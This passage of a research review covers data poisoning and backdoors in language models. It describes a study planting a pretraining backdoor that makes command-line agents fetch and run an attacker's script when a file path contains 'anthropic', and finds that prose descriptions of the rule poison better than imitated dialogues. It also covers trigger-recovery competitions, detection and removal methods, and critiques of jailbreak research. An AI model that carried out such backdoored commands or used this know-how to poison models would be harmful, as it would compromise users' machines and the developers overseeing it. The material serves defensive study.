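In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues closed some of those gaps with *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a project Rando helped supervise. They planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to act as command-line agents. That later training included reinforcement learning on real computing tasks.

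The study is also relevant to question 129, which is about out-of-context reasoning, a model's use of facts from its training data that do not appear in the prompt. The agenda's example is a model that answers in German when playing a character called Pangolin, because it learned from training documents that Pangolin answers in German. Anwar and colleagues asked whether an attacker could plant a weakness just by describing it in training data.

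Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. One imitated conversations in which an assistant runs the malicious command after the trigger. The other only stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. They also compared a rare string of symbols as the trigger with any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target's computer.

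Descriptions worked much better than imitated conversations. With the file-path trigger, the 4B agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with descriptions and 3.2% with imitated conversations. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and zero. Hu and colleagues think that later training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not change what the model has learned as fact. Descriptions are also harder to filter out because they look like ordinary technical writing.

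Describing a harmful action in documents is therefore an effective way to poison a model, at least when the action is a fixed command. The documents contained the command, so the agent only had to reproduce it. Hu and colleagues did not show that an attacker can plant behaviour the model has to work out for itself, such as inserting a suitable flaw into each program it edits.

The study also does not show that 250 documents could hijack an agent. The 0.1% dose amounts to about 500,000 short documents. The team also tried 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger. These totaled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. In a single training run, the 4B agent then ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. That might be enough for an attacker who can try many times, but it is far less reliable than the backdoor in the earlier study, which made models produce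 gibberish. The team did not test the stronger file-path trigger at low doses.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In 2024 the evidence on question 128 conflicted about the effect of model size. Wan and colleagues, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), used 100 poisoned examples to make models misclassify negative text as positive. The attack worked much better on models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters than on one with 770 million. But when they tried to degrade the models' answers generally, the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

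Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, then ran a much broader test, fine-tuning 24 open models with 1.5B to 72B parameters on data that was up to 2% poisoned. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, though in Google's Gemma 2 family they probably learned it more slowly. The evidence on backdoors was only suggestive.

The pretraining studies held different things constant, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same text and the same poison, and the success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6B parameters to 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text, and the success rate stayed about the same. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned document, and the extra clean text may roughly cancel that effect.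 Both results imply that developers can't rely on size to protect a model.

### Images and encodings

Question 130 is about poisoned data in images and in encodings such as base64, which writes data as letters and digits. Safety training may not cover such material, so Anwar and colleagues suspected that an attacker could hide a backdoor there. The pretraining experiments by Zhang, Souly, Hu and their colleagues all used plain text, so they do not test this.

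Researchers have done more work on defending collections of captioned images. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for suspicious patterns shared by many image-text pairs, on the reasoning that a poisoned set must pull training in a common direction. The filter suppressed diverse attacks across 19 configurations without knowing how much of the data was poisoned. It also removed harmless examples from clean collections, and attacks designed to evade it are still a problem.

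### Finding and removing backdoors

Developers can't inspect every document, so question 131 is how to find and remove backdoors in a finished model. Rando helped run a direct test of this at the 2024 SaTML conference. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers planted a different trigger in each of five Llama-2 7B models. They used Rando and Tramèr's method with a 25% poisoning rate to make the backdoors strong. Contestants had to find strings of 5 to 15 tokens that made each model's answers as harmful as possible.

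Twelve teams submitted valid entries. On the organisers' scale, where lower means more harmful, the planted triggers scored −37.7 in total and the best team's strings scored −33.4, compared with 12.0 for no trigger. One contestant recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed another by one exclamation mark.

The competition made triggers easier to find than they would usually be in practice. The two best entries compared the five models with each other. All five came from the same original model, so the tokens whose internal representations differed most between models were likely to belong to a trigger. A developer with one suspicious model usually has nothing similar to compare it with. The organisers had also hinted that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

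For one model, the winning team found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off a backdoor. A defender may therefore notice a backdoor without finding the original trigger, but blocking the original trigger alone will not make the model safe.

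In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues proposed a newer approach, which lets a suspect model generate text freely in the hope that it reproduces its poisoned training text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this idea on a model with a backdoor about obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with it. However, the trigger was a theme, and a fixed string might surface more easily.

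*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports experiments in which a defender could learn a trigger from about as many examples as the attacker had needed to plant it, even when the trigger combined several strings. This gives defenders some hope in principle, but the defender needed correct labels showing which inputs set off the backdoor, and getting those labels is the main difficulty.

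Removing a backdoor requires knowing which parts of the model to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) traces backdoors that make 1B and 8B models switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed it. A tool that reliably detects a trigger may therefore identify the wrong features to change.

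Filtering the data beforehand is not a reliable alternative. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poison that can survive such filters even when the defender knows exactly how the attack works and what it targets. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to limit what an agent can do by running it in an isolated environment, giving it few permissions, and having a person or a classifier check risky commands first. The backdoor stays in the model, but a malicious command has to pass those checks before it can do harm.

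## How the paper framed open problems, and Rando's 2025 argument about them

By 2025 Rando publicly doubted that research on attacking and defending LLMs was making progress. "Foundational Challenges" is more hopeful, partly because of how its authors chose and worded their problems.

Anwar and colleagues call a challenge foundational if assuring the safety of LLMs would be very difficult without overcoming it. They prioritized challenges that were ready for research, relevant to the harms of current and upcoming models, and "unambiguous", meaning not speculative. Jailbreaks are unambiguous in this fairly weak sense because nobody doubts that they exist, even though researchers disagree about what counts as a successful one.

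The agenda's thesis-sized questions are deliberately open-ended. Question 115, for example, is how to standardise tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection, but it includes no criterion for when a standard is good enough. A doctoral student can nearly always make some progress on a question like that, but it is hard to tell when anyone has answered it.

Anwar and colleagues describe work on adversarial robustness (how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour under hostile input) as a "perpetual cycle" of better attacks and better defences, and they don't expect a final answer on security. They value both attacks and defences, since attacks expose deeper problems in a model and defences help remove them. They add in brackets that a defence may only conceal the problem.

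After the success of LLMs, many academics came to feel that important research required resources only companies had. Anwar and colleagues also wrote the agenda partly to rebut this view, and they call alignment and safety "ripe fields for contributions by academic researchers". They cite a historical argument by Saphra and colleagues that the gap in resources is temporary, and that data and evaluation are still the main bottlenecks. They also complain that the safety agendas companies publish mostly promote each company's own lines of research.

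"Foundational Challenges" lists many of its own limitations. The agenda covers only LLMs, so it leaves out image generators, recommender systems and robots. It also omits the theory of agency and systems that could be mathematically proven safe. The governance section focuses mainly on the United States, Europe and China. Putting the social questions in a separate chapter made the document easier to use, but it obscures how closely they are tied to the technical ones. The authors also expected some of their suggestions to go out of date, as the proposal to measure poison as a percentage of the training data already has.

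### Early reactions

Krueger and Anwar, writing only for themselves, were blunter than the agenda about jailbreaks and poisoning. They doubted that most jailbreak research was useful, and they called poisoning "an equally alarming security risk" that seemed highly neglected. The agenda also describes poisoning as badly under-researched, but it says jailbreak research is in its infancy, with plenty left to do.

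One reader of their announcement liked the agenda but objected to the phrase "safety/performance trade-offs". The reader thought it would mislead people working on governance, most of whom would never read the paper's caveats, and wanted wording that conveyed a lower bound on risk at a given level of performance. Presumably the reader worried that the phrase implies developers can always make a system safer by giving up some performance. Krueger found the point interesting and recalled introducing the term in slides that gave a paperweight as an example of an "AI system" that maximises safety. He still thought the term was acceptable but hoped for a better one.

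The journal gave the agenda a survey certification and an expert certification. According to the journal's *guidelines for reviewers*, the expert certification goes to papers whose authors are themselves highly rated reviewers. It is therefore little indication of the paper's quality.

### The position paper

In February 2025 Rando released *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* with Jie Zhang of ETH Zurich, his co-first author, and with Nicholas Carlini and Tramèr. Adversarial machine learning (ML) is the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The version in the proceedings of a 2026 conference has a harsher title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Its abstract also changes the warning in an earlier workshop version that another decade of work "may fail" to produce meaningful progress, replacing "may fail"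 with "may be failing".

Their point of comparison is the older research on image classifiers. There, an attacker adds a small change δ to an image x whose correct label is y. If f is the classifier and L measures how wrong its answer is, the attacker's problem is:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changed by more than 8/255 of its range

The formula specifies the attacker's goal and what the attacker may do, so different teams can compare results. The problem it defines is only a toy version of real security, yet researchers have not solved it after a decade. Rando and colleagues argue that the problems with LLMs are worse in three ways.

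**They are harder to define.** Machine unlearning, or making a model forget something, used to have an exact goal: after unlearning a training example, the model should be indistinguishable from one that never saw it. Some methods achieve this for small classifiers. With LLMs, developers want to remove whole subjects, such as how to make biological weapons, while keeping the model good at biology and virology. Nobody can list the documents that contain the unwanted knowledge or define exactly what it includes. A model that no longer states a fact may also still have it in its weights.

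**They are harder to solve.** The limit on pixel changes made sense because the right answer depends on the image. If someone swaps a photo of a cat for one of a dog, the classifier should answer "dog". Bomb-making instructions are unwanted whatever the user typed, so jailbreaks have no natural limit on the input. Harm also has no formula that an automated search could maximise, so these searches use a stand-in, such as whether the model's reply opens agreeably. Rando and colleagues describe the search through possible texts as close to random, and in 2025 human experts still found the strongest attacks. Defenders therefore could not generate worst cases automatically and train against them, as they do with images. Rando and colleagues see "little hope" of building defences on principled foundations.

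**They are harder to evaluate.** The authors list seven specific difficulties across six research areas, and only poisoning has all seven. A proper test compares a poisoned model with a clean one trained in the same way. Pretraining is too expensive to do this for leading models, and the authors cite the agenda on the cost. In other areas, the difficulty is the automated judge. A defence that blocks every answer the judge would mark as harmful gets a perfect score, even if the judge is often wrong.

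Rando and colleagues recommend that every paper state whether it aims to address real-world security or advance scientific understanding. A security paper can demonstrate an attack on a vaguely defined target, provided the potential harm is clear and immediate. A paper meant to advance understanding should take a narrow, formally defined problem, so that others can measure progress and build on it. They argue that if researchers can't solve the narrow problems, they have no hope of solving the vague ones.

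Rando's later work on pretraining follows this advice. For the 250-document result, he and his colleagues made their models produce gibberish because, as Anthropic explains, this gave "a clear, measurable objective" that they could check straight after pretraining. They measured perplexity, or how improbable the tokens in the output were. A rise of more than 50 already meant clearly worse text, and nobody had to judge what was harmful. The drawback is that this method gave a precise answer to a less important question, since gibberish matters less than a backdoor that bypasses safety training.

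### Which jailbreak papers are worth writing

Rando had made a related argument alone in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay in the Blogposts series of ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Rando compares jailbreak research to the competition for small gains on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. Many papers vary a known trick and report a success rate a few points higher. As evidence that this adds little, Rando notes that researchers still test defences with the original automated text attack rather than its slightly better successors.

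Rando thinks that, by default, researchers should not work on new jailbreaks. The exceptions are attacks that break a defence whose makers call it robust, reveal a new kind of weakness, or target a new kind of system, such as agents. Rando names new role-play scenarios as the most common example of work that adds nothing. Rando co-wrote a role-play paper in 2023, when the approach was newer.

This is close to Krueger and Anwar's doubt about jailbreak research, but here the opinion is certainly Rando's. Some colleagues replied that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build shared knowledge. Rando largely agreed, but thought the same people would achieve more on less crowded problems. Others said that authors judge the importance of their own work poorly. Rando conceded this too, and suggested asking outsiders for their views while planning a project.

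### Objections to the position paper

Rando and colleagues mention the objection that the problems may only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security, but they don't really rebut it. They accept that someone could define toy problems for LLMs, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, and that the field has mostly chosen not to. The objection weakens their claim that the problems are harder, but it doesn't undermine what they recommend.

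Jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image attacks. An image classifier has to recognize guacamole but never give that label to a cat, whereas an LLM only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. The authors answer that there are many ways to express the same dangerous knowledge, and an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

Many companies rely on layers of filters to make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but worry that outsiders can't test such systems rigorously. Later results from Anthropic's classifiers support the companies' approach somewhat more than the position paper did, but they come from Anthropic's own tests, which is the kind of evidence Rando and colleagues complained about.

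They also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that this is progress on average cases and that determined attackers can still make most models fail. The 2026 prompt injection competition supports both points, since some models were much harder to attack than others but attacks succeeded against all of them.

Some other specialists have strongly agreed in print. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), written at the same time, independently reached similar conclusions. Its authors promised to check their argument against events after a year or more, and invited critics to take part.

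### What changed between the agenda and the position paper

The agenda already contained most of the diagnosis. Anwar and colleagues wrote that an LLM attacker's goals and freedom were not "clear and formalized", which made robustness considerably more complex than in computer vision. They noted that the vision problem was still unsolved after years of intensive research, and saw no reason why models that accept images should fare better. In their chapter on in-context learning, they discussed theoretical results suggesting that some models may be impossible to secure against jailbreaks, though those results rely on unrealistic constructions.

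The position paper's verdict is harsher than the agenda's. The agenda treats the missing definitions as work that researchers can get on with, while the position paper argues that they are missing because LLMs are meant to be general-purpose. Such a system has no single task to secure, so a better benchmark would not supply the missing definition of harm. On this view, question 115 has no satisfactory general answer, and researchers should replace it with several narrower questions that do have satisfactory answers.

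Anwar and colleagues expect each round of attack and defence to strengthen the system, but Rando's essay compares much of this cycle to whack-a-mole. A developer patches one attack, someone changes it slightly, and neither learns anything about the underlying weakness.

Only Rando and Tramèr worked on both papers, although Carlini had commented on the agenda's early outlines, so this was not a change of mind by the agenda's authors as a group. In the position paper, Rando and his co-authors don't call the problems unsolvable, but they think the field can't currently tell whether it is solving them. That is a serious criticism of a cycle that is supposed to produce continuous improvement.

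### Whether academics can do this work

Rando's career gives mixed support to the agenda's case for academic research. Rando and Tramèr planted their RLHF backdoor as a two-person university team, and competitions with academic organisers produced useful evidence on attacks and backdoors. Rando was a doctoral student when he made his argument about jailbreak papers, and the argument required no computing.

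Rando lists the first pretraining study, by contrast, as work done at Meta, and did the second with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. A common rule of thumb is that training computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that rule, the second study's 72 models together needed about three times as much computation as Llama-2 7B. At the agenda's hourly prices, and assuming similar efficiency, that would cost roughly $600,000 to $830,000.

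Academics can still use the agenda's cheaper substitute, which is to resume training an open model. But even for simple backdoors, researchers needed the expensive experiments to establish that the substitute could be trusted.

Anwar and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. In their chapter on governance, they warn that most AI researchers have taken money from large technology companies, and that the cost of LLM research could deepen this dependence. Question 190 is about how corporate power influences research. In Rando's case, the companies' involvement helped produce findings that were awkward for them, so there is no sign that it softened the results. But it meant that outsiders without similar resources could not easily reproduce the findings.
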